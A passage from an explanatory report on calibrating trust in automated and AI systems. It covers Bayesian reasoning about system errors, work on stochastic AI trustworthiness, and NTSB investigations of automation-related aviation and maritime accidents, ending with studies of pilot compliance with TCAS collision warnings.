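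Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a more general version of this result, known as the hot stove effect. As in Lee and See's feedback loop, people who underrate something use it less, so they discover their mistake more slowly than people who overrate it and keep using it. In one example, the results of using something have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below zero. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative about 59% of the time. This bias can arise even if the learner never avoids the thing completely.

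Careful reasoning does not fully remove the effect. Denrell also considers learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and use something more when they think better of it. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case, with bell-shaped distributions, most of them end up below that average, and a minority with very favourable beliefs offsets them. So a survey that found most users underrating a system would not show that those users had reasoned badly.

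### When one error is good evidence

An error may be a reason to stop using a system if the user does not yet know how often it errs. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system errs 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it errs 10% of the time. The table shows what the user should believe after different experiences.

| What the user has seen | Chance that it is the better system | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
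|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 1.9% |
| An error on the first use | 47% | 5.7% |
| 99 right answers, then an error | 99.99% | 1.0% |

The second row follows from Bayes' rule. The chance of having the better system and seeing an error is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance of having the worse system and seeing an error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After an error, the chance of having the better system is therefore 0.009/0.019, or about 47%.

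The third row is easier to follow using odds. The user starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the better system. An error is ten times as likely from the worse system, so it divides the odds by ten. A right answer is 1.1 times as likely from the better system, so it multiplies the odds by 1.1. About 24 right answers therefore cancel one error. After 99 right answers and one error, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 in favour of the better system.

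Whether to quit still depends on the alternative, which here is the user's own judgement. After an error on the first use, the chance that the system's next answer is wrong is 5.7%. If the system's errors and the user's are equally harmful, a user who is wrong 8% of the time should keep relying on the system, while one who is wrong 5% of the time has a slight reason to switch. The second user would do better to keep watching the system's answers without acting on them, if that takes little effort. Another two dozen right answers would restore the user's original confidence.

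The deterministic standard amounts to considering the wrong possibilities. Suppose a user thinks that a system either never errs or is faulty and errs 10% of the time. A single error rules out the first possibility, however many right answers came before it, so after 99 right answers and one error, the user is certain that the system is faulty. Yet a system that errs 10% of the time would give 99 right answers in a row only about once in 34,000 attempts. The user has applied Bayes' rule correctly but never considered that the system might be good and still err occasionally.

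### Chien and Danks on trust in stochastic systems

In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) ask whether anyone can be justified in trusting a system that may behave differently in the same situation. Trust, as they define it, is more demanding than the attitude Lee and See describe. It means making oneself vulnerable because one has good reason to expect the other party to act in ways that support one's values. A system is trustworthy for a particular person if that person should trust it in this way.

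Their main worry is about systems that support a person's values most of the time. They imagine an AI system that usually helps a doctor reach a safe and accurate diagnosis but occasionally suggests one that goes against good medical practice. Because the doctor cannot tell when this will happen, they have to stay vigilant, which removes much of the benefit of trusting the system. One bad suggestion may make the doctor doubt all the others, including earlier ones. A doctor who has seen only good suggestions may trust the system too much.

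Chien and Danks then consider the usual ways people decide whether to trust something. People can try a system themselves, but if it does something odd once in 10,000 outputs, someone who tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance of seeing the odd behavior. People also trust doctors and other professionals because of their role, but a system that recommends different treatments for the same patient at different times does not fit that role well. A friend's good experience is weaker evidence if the system may behave differently for the next person.

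They consider two remedies and find both insufficient. Developers could hide the variation, so that everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. Users would then lose the variety that is useful when they want ideas, and they might mistake one of many reasonable answers for the only correct one. Fixing the answer also would not make it correct, so everyone who asks could get the same wrong answer.

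The other remedy is to let users control the variation with a dial. But a user who asks an image generator for a grilled cheese sandwich may welcome different kinds of bread and still want the program to be strict about what counts as a sandwich, and a single dial would change both. Separate dials for every stage would require users to understand how the program works, and might make it seem unstable.

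Chien and Danks therefore propose a narrower definition of stochasticity, under which variation matters only if it affects something the user cares about or has a cause the user does not know. In a picture of a sandwich, the kind of bread may not matter to the user, but a kitten between the slices does. Their definition also covers a sandwich-making robot that always stops working above a certain temperature, if its user does not know about the limit. The robot is deterministic for its engineers, but its user cannot predict when it will stop.

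This definition explains why people can reasonably accept some variation and reject the rest. Practitioners have reached a similar position. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who build software with AI or put AI into their products. One of them, an architect of defence surveillance systems, said "people will not use the system" if they ask the same question twice and get completely different results. But the architect also said success is "no longer digital, on or off", and accepted variation in a language model's wording as long as the facts were correct. The architect kept those facts in a separate, deterministic part of the system.

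Chien and Danks's positive proposal is less convincing. They want researchers to model the values that shape a system's output and compare them with the user's, and they hold that a system whose values match the user's is trustworthy regardless of stochasticity. They admit that this would take a lot of data and that the results might be hard to interpret. They also leave a problem unresolved, since good values do not guarantee competence. A diagnostic system could weigh safety exactly as a patient does and still misread one scan in ten, so the patient would also need to know its error rate.

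The claim about vigilance also depends on the stakes. Under the rule for checking advice, if the harm from following a wrong answer is 10 and the system is right 99% of the time, a check is worth making only if its burden is less than 0.1 on the same scale. A doctor should probably check a diagnosis at that error rate, but someone choosing a film doesn't need to check the recommendation.

### When it is right to expect no errors

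The deterministic standard suits a calculator. If a calculator gives 54 for 7 × 8, the user should stop using it, even if its previous thousand answers were right. The rules of arithmetic are completely specified, and working calculators hardly ever break them, so a fault explains the wrong answer much better than bad luck does. The standard also suits a safety interlock, such as the switch that prevents a microwave oven from running with its door open. If the oven runs with the door open even once, that is enough evidence to stop using it.

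Bayes' rule supports this when the claimed error rate is very low. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a software architect whose driver-assistance systems have a target of one failure per 100 million hours. If a system met that target, the chance of a failure in its first 1,000 hours would be about one in 100,000. A failure in that time would therefore be strong evidence that the system does not meet its target.

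Even the strictest industries require repeatable behaviour and still set a target failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, but sets a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Repeatable software is easier to test and investigate, and the target allows for something still going wrong.

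Quitting at the first error also makes sense if errors repeat. If a navigation app directs a commuter over a closed bridge, it will probably do so again tomorrow, so the app's 99% accuracy elsewhere is no help on that route. Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose a hospital program calculates 100 doses a day and 1% of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, a pharmacist who corrects one has little reason to distrust the next dose. But if the program's data feed fails on one day in 100 and every dose that day is wrong, the first error means that the other 99 doses are wrong too. The average error rate is still 1%, but the pharmacist should stop using the program after the first error.

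A component may need to be almost perfect because a task uses it many times. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a program that inspects manufactured items by examining up to 30 images of each. If it classifies 95% of images correctly and one mistake makes the verdict on an item wrong, it will misjudge 78.5% of items with 30 images (1 − 0.95³⁰). To judge 95% of those items correctly, it would have to classify 99.83% of images correctly. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster on a few difficult items, the program will misjudge fewer items. Even so, a manufacturer could reasonably reject a program that classifies 95% of images correctly.

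One failure can also reveal a fault in the design. An engineer who worked on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about a team that gave a vehicle more autonomy without repeating its earlier tests. In a controlled trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course and set off its emergency stop. The engineer concluded that the team had bypassed its own safety process. The team could find out why the vehicle had failed, so it did not need to know how often the vehicle would fail. Most users of a chatbot or a forecasting program cannot investigate an error this way, so they have to treat it as one result among many.

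Some systems usually fail harmlessly but occasionally fail disastrously. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among AI agents, and it makes average accuracy a poor guide to whether an agent is safe to use. Rabanser and colleagues think that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough if a person checks the output before it takes effect, but not if the agent works unattended.

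### Overtrust after a good demonstration

The deterministic standard causes undertrust only after an error. Before that, it tends to cause overtrust, because anyone who thinks a system either works or doesn't will take one success as proof that it works. That inference is reasonable for a calculator, which will multiply the same two numbers correctly every time, but an AI agent may book a flight correctly one day and fail on the same request the next.

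Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more consistent.

A single demonstration reveals little about how often an agent will succeed. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent's success rate is equally likely to be 99% or 70%. One successful demonstration should raise the buyer's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to only about 59%. Ten independent successes in a row should raise it to about 97%.

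The buyer should learn even less if the seller chose which run to show. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Even an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one good run in five attempts for the seller to record.

Chien and Danks give the example of a self-driving car that operates safely 99% of the time and gives no warning when it is about to operate unsafely. Its owner may come to assume it is always safe and ignore precautions such as the override. If each trip independently has a 99% chance of being safe, about 90% of owners will have no unsafe trips in their first ten, and about 37% will have none in their first hundred. Owners who think a car either works or doesn't will see no reason to stay ready to take over.

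## Accident investigations: crews who relied too much on automation

An airline pilot whose autopilot has worked on every flight is in much the same position as a car owner who has never had an unsafe trip. Investigators have studied in great detail the accidents that can happen when crews rely too much on automation. They were already warning about such reliance in the early 1970s, and their reports remain the most vivid evidence of misuse.

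### How an investigation works

The US Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate all of the country's civil aircraft accidents, along with major accidents involving other forms of transport, as the NTSB (2014) explained in a letter to Asiana Airlines. The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of each accident and recommends ways to prevent others. Its purpose is not to settle who should pay, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, a rule printed at the front of *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (NTSB, 2008).

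An appendix to *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes how the NTSB investigated a crash near Miami. The NTSB heard of the crash within 45 minutes and sent a team at once. Separate groups studied the wreckage, the engines, the weather, air traffic control, the flight recorders and other subjects. The airline, the manufacturers, the regulator and the unions all took part. The NTSB held a public hearing in March and adopted its report in June, less than six months after the crash.

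One recorder logged 62 measurements, including speed, altitude, thrust and the positions of the controls. Another recorded the sounds and voices in the cockpit. Such recorders show what an aircraft did and what its crew said, but not what the crew saw or believed. Investigators learn what the crew believed by interviewing survivors, and otherwise have to infer it from behaviour.

Investigators also test other explanations. A post-mortem found a tumour in the Eastern captain's skull that could have narrowed his field of vision and made him miss the movement of his instruments. His family, friends and fellow pilots had seen no sign of poor sight, and the NTSB concluded that the tumour played no part in the accident. It also tested most of the aircraft's autopilot computers by flying them in another aircraft of the same type.

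### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 carrying 307 people from Seoul hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco after a flight of about ten hours. Three passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reconstructs the approach from the NTSB's full report.

A trainee captain was flying. He had about 9,700 hours of experience, but only 33.5 of them were in airline service on the 777. The instructor beside him had more than 3,000 hours on the 777 and was teaching for the first time. A first officer watched from the seat behind them.

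The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service. The trainee had never landed a 777 without it outside a simulator. A controller also asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, which left them less time to slow down and descend. As they passed the last checkpoint, a little over five miles out, they were 450 feet too high.

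The trainee had just set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height the aircraft would climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. He then selected "flight level change" mode, expecting the aircraft to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot flies towards the target altitude. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, added power.

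The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. When a pilot overrides the autothrottle this way, it switches to a mode called HOLD and leaves the levers where the pilot put them. From then on, no automatic system was controlling the aircraft's speed. The cockpit display showed the change of mode, but none of the three pilots noticed.

The trainee told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to controlling the speed after he had overridden it. He also thought it would always keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed. The 777 has a feature that does this, but it doesn't work in HOLD.

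The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. They switched off each of the two flight directors, which show pilots how to steer, and then switched one back on, but the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. The 777's manuals did not mention this effect, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from the board meeting on the accident.

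| Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed correct and height nearly so, but engines idling and descent too fast |
| 219 ft | About 130 knots | Four red lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low |
| About 90 ft | About 110 knots | The instructor called "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 39 ft | 103 knots | The control column shook to warn of a stall |

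Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. The aircraft was at the right speed at that height, but it was still slowing to a much lower speed. The engines were turning at 24% of their rated speed instead of about 56%, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Either figure was reason enough to climb away and try again, and the crew still had over half a minute before impact.

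In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) reports how two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, explained why the pilots were slow to notice the low speed. The instructor took about 17 seconds and the trainee at least 24. The instructor was busy with the landing checklist, and the trainee was worried about the lights beside the runway because he thought four red lights would make him fail the training flight. When they appeared, he pulled back on the control column, which slowed the aircraft further.

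A pilot can usually feel the speed falling because the column takes more and more force to hold. But the trainee had not adjusted the trim to relieve that force, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds and could easily have missed an increase of a few pounds.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (NTSB, 2014) identifies four crew errors as the probable cause of the crash. The crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the speed properly, and they abandoned the landing too late.

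Several factors contributed to these failures. The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and neither Boeing's documents nor Asiana's training described them adequately. The pilots did not announce their mode changes in the standard way. The trainee had too little training in visual approaches, the instructor supervised him inadequately, and the crew were tired.

The NTSB named reliance on automation, along with expectation, workload and fatigue, as a reason for the poor monitoring, but neither list contains the word "over-reliance". The Board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, went further. According to GBH, a public broadcaster, he said the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". The airline argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed, and that its designers should have made it do so in HOLD.

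Investigators found similar misunderstandings among Asiana's other pilots, which supports the airline's argument. However, Rosenkrans also reports that one of the airline's ground instructors had warned a class that included the trainee about this exact exception. The instructor thought Boeing's manual should include a clearer warning. Cox said that the airline neither changed its own manuals nor raised the matter with Boeing.

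### Eastern 401

Forty years earlier, a crew had lost track of their altitude in a similar way. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that shows the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. Both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to find out what was wrong.

The captain told the second officer to go below and look at the wheel. At that moment the aircraft dipped slightly. The NTSB suggested that the captain had pressed against the control wheel as he turned to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, was enough to release the altitude hold without disconnecting the autopilot. The autopilot then kept the nose at a steady angle but no longer held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. A light on the panel went out, and the letters "ALT"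 disappeared from the displays.

About two minutes later the pilots started reducing power, probably because they saw that they were flying too fast and did not look at the other instruments. The aircraft began to descend. When it was 250 feet too low, a chord sounded in the cockpit for half a second, and nobody mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft crashed in the Everglades and 101 people died.

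The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight, when the faulty light had distracted them. It discussed reliance on automation only in its analysis, and warned there that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable. Pilots at the hearing said they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

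About half a minute before the crash, a controller noticed that his radar display showed the aircraft at 900 feet. The reading was correct, but he knew that the display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three radar sweeps, so he did not think the aircraft was in danger. He asked the crew how things were "comin' along", and they replied that they would like to turn back. In the terms of the four-outcome table, the controller under-relied on his display and the crew over-relied on the autopilot.

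### The Royal Majesty

Lee and See's example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which developed much more slowly. In June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a cable that came loose from the ship's GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure.

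Without the satellite signal, the GPS receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates. These did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

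An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But both estimates now used the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart wasn't an independent check.

Other clues appeared as the ship neared land. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one, but it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles from the one he was looking for. The officer who took over the watch never found the next buoy, but told the captain that he had seen it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the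 reports but did nothing about them.

The ship ran aground 17 miles off course, about 34 hours after leaving port (Lee and See give 24). Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. This time the NTSB included "overreliance" in the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it, and the last officer's failure to act on the clues.

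### How the checking lapsed

In all three accidents, the crew left a task to automation that usually did it well, the automation stopped doing it with little warning, and nobody noticed until it was too late.

| | Asiana 214 | Eastern 401 | Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Control of speed | Control of altitude | Satellite positioning |
| **What signalled the change** | A mode name on a display | A light going out | One second of chirps and small letters on a screen |
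| **When the crew realised** | About 90 feet above the water | Seven seconds before impact | After running aground |

The usual explanation is that people check automation less after a long period of reliable service. Researchers call this complacency and have studied it in simulators. This explanation fits the Royal Majesty best, because the NTSB thought that three and a half years of good service might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position. In that time the alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal was poor. The officers had learned that silence meant all was well, and no failure they had seen had contradicted this.

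Good past experience with the automation explains the two aircraft accidents less well. The L-1011 had been in service for only four months, and its captain had flown the type for 280 hours. The Asiana trainee was even newer to the 777. If good experience had made these pilots confident, most of it came from other aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity, because they did not distinguish between modes in which the automation did a job and modes in which it did not.

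Lack of practice also took different forms. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Bramble thought that the trainee's ability to plan a descent without guidance had probably faded from disuse. Eastern's pilots had little practice with one autopilot mode because company rules prohibited it, and they did not know how little force would change the aircraft's path. The ship's officers still knew how to navigate by buoys, soundings and a second radio system but had stopped doing it carefully, which shows that this kind of accident can happen even when a crew has kept its skills.

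### Whether these crews trusted too much

The Asiana trainee's mistake counts as overtrust because he expected the autothrottle to control the speed in a mode in which it could not. But "overtrust" covers two different mistakes. A person may know what a system does but overestimate how often it succeeds, or may misunderstand what it is doing. The trainee made the second mistake. The NTSB found that the aircraft and its systems had behaved as designed, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, so knowing how rarely autothrottles break down would not have helped him.

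A pilot who overestimates a system's reliability needs to see how often it fails, while one who misunderstands its modes needs better training or a simpler design. The NTSB recommended both for the 777. Regularly checking the speed would help in either case, which may be why investigators so often recommend more monitoring.

It is harder to say whether the Eastern crew overtrusted their autopilot. They behaved as if they were sure it would hold their altitude, but they may have been so absorbed by the light that they did not think about the autopilot at all. Flight recorder data cannot show whether they would have checked the altimeter more often if they had trusted the autopilot less. Even in the Royal Majesty investigation, where the officers had testified, the NTSB concluded only that they "may have believed" a second source was unnecessary.

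Hindsight makes the inference even less reliable. An investigator knows which clues mattered, whereas the crew saw them among many others that did not. The NTSB allowed for this once in its Royal Majesty investigation. Less than two hours before the grounding, fishermen had tried to radio a cruise ship at a position 17 miles from where the watch officer believed he was. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he had not answered, because nothing in the call suggested that it was urgent or meant for him. It was much less forgiving about the red lights and the missing buoy, because he had reason to connect these with his own ship and had lied about the buoy.

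To limit hindsight, we can ask whether a check was worth making given what the crew knew beforehand. The ship's second positioning system, Loran-C, was in the chart room with the GPS receiver, so an officer plotting a position could have compared the two in moments. If this took a dollar's worth of his time and a grounding could cost $7 million, the comparison was worth making as long as it had more than one chance in seven million of preventing a grounding. The officers would have been right to skip it only if GPS were extraordinarily reliable. The charge of misuse therefore holds regardless of how they felt about the GPS.

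The same argument is weaker against the Asiana crew. Checking the airspeed takes only a second, but each pilot had several other things to look at. They had a better opportunity to avoid the crash at 500 feet, when the airline's rule required them to abandon the landing, which they could have done without understanding the autothrottle.

### The flights that leave no report

Even if all these judgements are right, accident reports cannot show how common misuse is. Lacagnina cites industry statistics that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Almost any crew would therefore have carried on as the Asiana crew did, and nearly all crews that do so land without an accident. Investigators seldom examine those flights, or flights on which a pilot notices a silent mode change and corrects it in time.

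The benefits of automation are even harder to count. Suppose a group of airlines would have 50 low-speed crashes in a decade without automatic speed control, but has only five with it, all because pilots relied on the system when it was off. Investigators would write five reports, all about over-reliance, and nobody would write about the 45 crashes the system prevented. Someone who read only the reports might tell pilots to use the system less, and some of those 45 crashes would then happen.

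Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Hart as saying that "automation has made aviation safer", in the same statement in which he criticised the Asiana crew. The NTSB also asked for more automatic help after each of these accidents. After Eastern 401, it urged the regulator to speed up rules requiring devices that warn crews when they are approaching the ground. After the Royal Majesty, it wanted ships' systems to compare positions from several receivers and alert the crew to any mismatch. After Asiana 214, it called for a low-speed warning suited to landing, because the 777's existing one was meant for cruising flight.

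Disuse can cause crashes too. Investigators can find it when the recorders show a correct warning that the crew did not follow, as in the 2002 Überlingen collision, but not when the crew had switched the device off months earlier or the airline had never bought it. Accident files are therefore likely to contain more cases of misuse than disuse, even if the two do equal harm.

### What pilots have asked of AI

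In 2025 the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and its European counterpart, the ECA, drew on this experience in a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want AI in the cockpit to offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it arrived at the options and how confident it is in each. Pilots would choose among the options and be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output. The position also calls for regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system, which in the federations' view rules out systems whose reasoning nobody can trace.

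The federations also want pilots to have "calibrated trust", with neither overtrust nor undertrust. They object to regulators promoting trust in AI for its own sake, and think trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits. They have a stake in this, since they represent the people AI might replace, but the accidents support this part of their case. A pilot who had understood HOLD would have known that he had to control the speed himself.

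The accidents give less support to the demand for an override. All three crews could override their automation at any time. The Asiana trainee did so, which turned off his speed control. The Eastern captain may have done so without noticing. An override protects a crew only if they know that something is wrong and what the automation will do after they intervene.

Giving pilots several options gives them a chance to catch bad advice, but also more chances to reject good advice, and comparing the options takes time. These drawbacks may be acceptable when a crew is choosing an airport to divert to, but offering options would be a poor design for a collision warning, which may leave the crew only seconds to climb or descend.

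## Flight records and pilot interviews: warnings not followed

The designers of a collision warning have to choose one manoeuvre and rely on the pilots to fly it. Radar stations in Europe and the United States record these warnings whether or not an accident follows, so the recordings avoid the selection bias of accident files. Researchers can use the recordings to measure how often pilots do not follow a warning, but they have had to ask the pilots why.

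### How TCAS works

Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping airliners apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for the rare occasions when they fail. This onboard computer exchanges radio signals with the transponders of other aircraft to locate them and predict whether any will come dangerously close.

TCAS warns the crew in two stages. A traffic advisory marks the other aircraft on a display so that the pilots can look for it and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), in which a recorded voice gives an order such as "climb, climb" or "level off, level off" and the instruments show which vertical speeds to avoid. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

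According to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, pilots must respond to the first resolution advisory within five seconds and to any later one within two and a half. They may give priority to a stall or ground warning, but they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. In slides on the study, also titled *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, and would cut it further if pilots complied better.

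Most pilots rarely receive a real TCAS advisory. One large European short-haul airline had one for every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Pilots therefore have very little experience of their own to help them judge whether TCAS is usually right, and depend on their training and other pilots' stories.

### The Überlingen collision

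On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have alerted him to the conflict. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

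A few seconds later TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already started down, and they kept descending after the controller repeated his instruction. He did not know what TCAS had told either crew. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew may have trusted TCAS well enough and still rejected its correct advice because they believed that the rules put the controller first, so this may not be a case of disuse. A controller with a radar picture had given them conflicting advice before TCAS did, and then insisted on it. Their operating manual described TCAS as an addition to air traffic control and gave great weight to obeying the controller. International guidance was unclear about which to follow. The German investigators named these contradictions among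 the causes, along with the staffing in Zurich.

The four-outcome table does not fit this case well either, because whether TCAS's advice to one crew is right depends on what the other crew does. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,000 feet below it. The 757's crew correctly followed their advisory, but this put them in the Tupolev's path because its crew did not follow theirs. Pilots therefore need a common rule as well as good judgement about each advisory.

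EUROCONTROL's *Follow the RA!* (2002), a bulletin from the same month, describes a less serious encounter between a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. The 737's pilot received a "climb" advisory but kept following a controller's instruction to descend. If the pilot had followed TCAS, each aircraft would have needed to move only 300 feet to pass 600 feet apart. Instead, the encounter led to a new conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet.

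The version of TCAS available since 1999 could reverse advisories that were not working, but EUROCONTROL explains that it failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. This could happen when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The next version detects that a crew is not complying and, if there is time, reverses the other crew's advisory.

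*Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance from IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL, requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states the same duty. The rule is now clear, but it was not when the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller.

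### What radar recordings show

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. For *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) collected 12 months of these reports from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, because a pilot may not have time to respond, which left 1,176 first advisories. Almost two thirds were instructions to level off. TCAS usually issues these when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned height while another aircraft is flying at the next level, 1,000 feet beyond it.

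Michalski and Drozdowski scored the pilots' responses in two ways. In Method A, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed TCAS required. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski could assess. They responded too weakly to 24%, flew in the opposite direction in 34% and overdid the manoeuvre in 5%.

Eight seconds is too early to apply such a strict test. In the standard model of a pilot's response, the pilot takes five seconds to react and the aircraft then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the 1,500 feet a minute that a "descend" advisory requires, so even a response that matches the model takes 8.1 seconds and narrowly fails.

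The test is even harsher on some pilots who receive a TCAS advisory to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when the advisory comes, a pilot who reacts after five seconds and levels off at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds. Method A can count this as flying in the opposite direction, even though the pilot's response meets the standard.

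Method B allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the pilot's reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It counts a pilot as following the advisory if the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by a set time, which is eight seconds after the advisory in the results below. The level-off row combines the advisories against further climb with those against further descent.

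| Advisory | Followed | Weak response | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb** (148) | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| **Descend** (122) | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| **Level off** (759) | 63% | 28% | 4% | Under 1% | 5% |
| **All** (1,029) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The lower figure of 38% is better known because the study's first release, in October 2020, contained only Method A. Citing that release, FlightGlobal reported that pilots had flown opposite to a third of the advisories, and that the international associations of pilots and controllers found the trend "alarming". In *What's going on up there?*, an article on the release, Drozdowski and Michalski put the share flown the wrong way or not followed at 58%. They devised Method B after presenting these results to other experts, some of whom doubted that pilots could respond so quickly.

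After minor corrections, the 2022 edition still gives 38% for Method A at eight seconds, but it adds the 55% for Method B. Method A also produces 55% if the scoring waits until 12 seconds. Much of the difference between 38% and 55% therefore comes from how long the researchers gave the pilots to respond, and the pilots' performance did not improve between editions. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, but they want data from the aircraft before deciding which method is better. Radar updates each aircraft's position only every four seconds, so any single score is rough.

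Slow reactions account for many of the poor responses to level-off advisories, but not for pilots' failure to climb. Eight seconds after a "climb" advisory began, 35 pilots had not responded. For 13 of them, the advisory ended within the next four seconds. Of the other 22, 20 had still not responded at 12 seconds and two had begun to move the wrong way. Pilots flying level were especially unlikely to react. Radar showed no response from 24 of the 38 crews who received a TCAS advisory to climb or descend while flying level.

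Airline pilots also followed more advisories than business aircraft pilots did (59% versus 40% by Method B). Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between Airbus and Boeing crews.

A crew can also disuse TCAS before any advisory by leaving it in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no instructions for avoiding a collision. In 14 days of recordings, 696 of 122,068 airline flights, or 0.6%, spent at least five minutes in this mode above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake, so deliberate disuse of this kind seems rare at cruising height. Pilots do sometimes choose this mode for a few minutes when landing beside another aircraft on a parallel runway, to avoid advisories about an aircraft they are already watching. On another 1.4% of the recorded flights, TCAS was broken, switched off or not installed. In most of Europe,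 an airline may legally fly with a broken unit for up to ten days.

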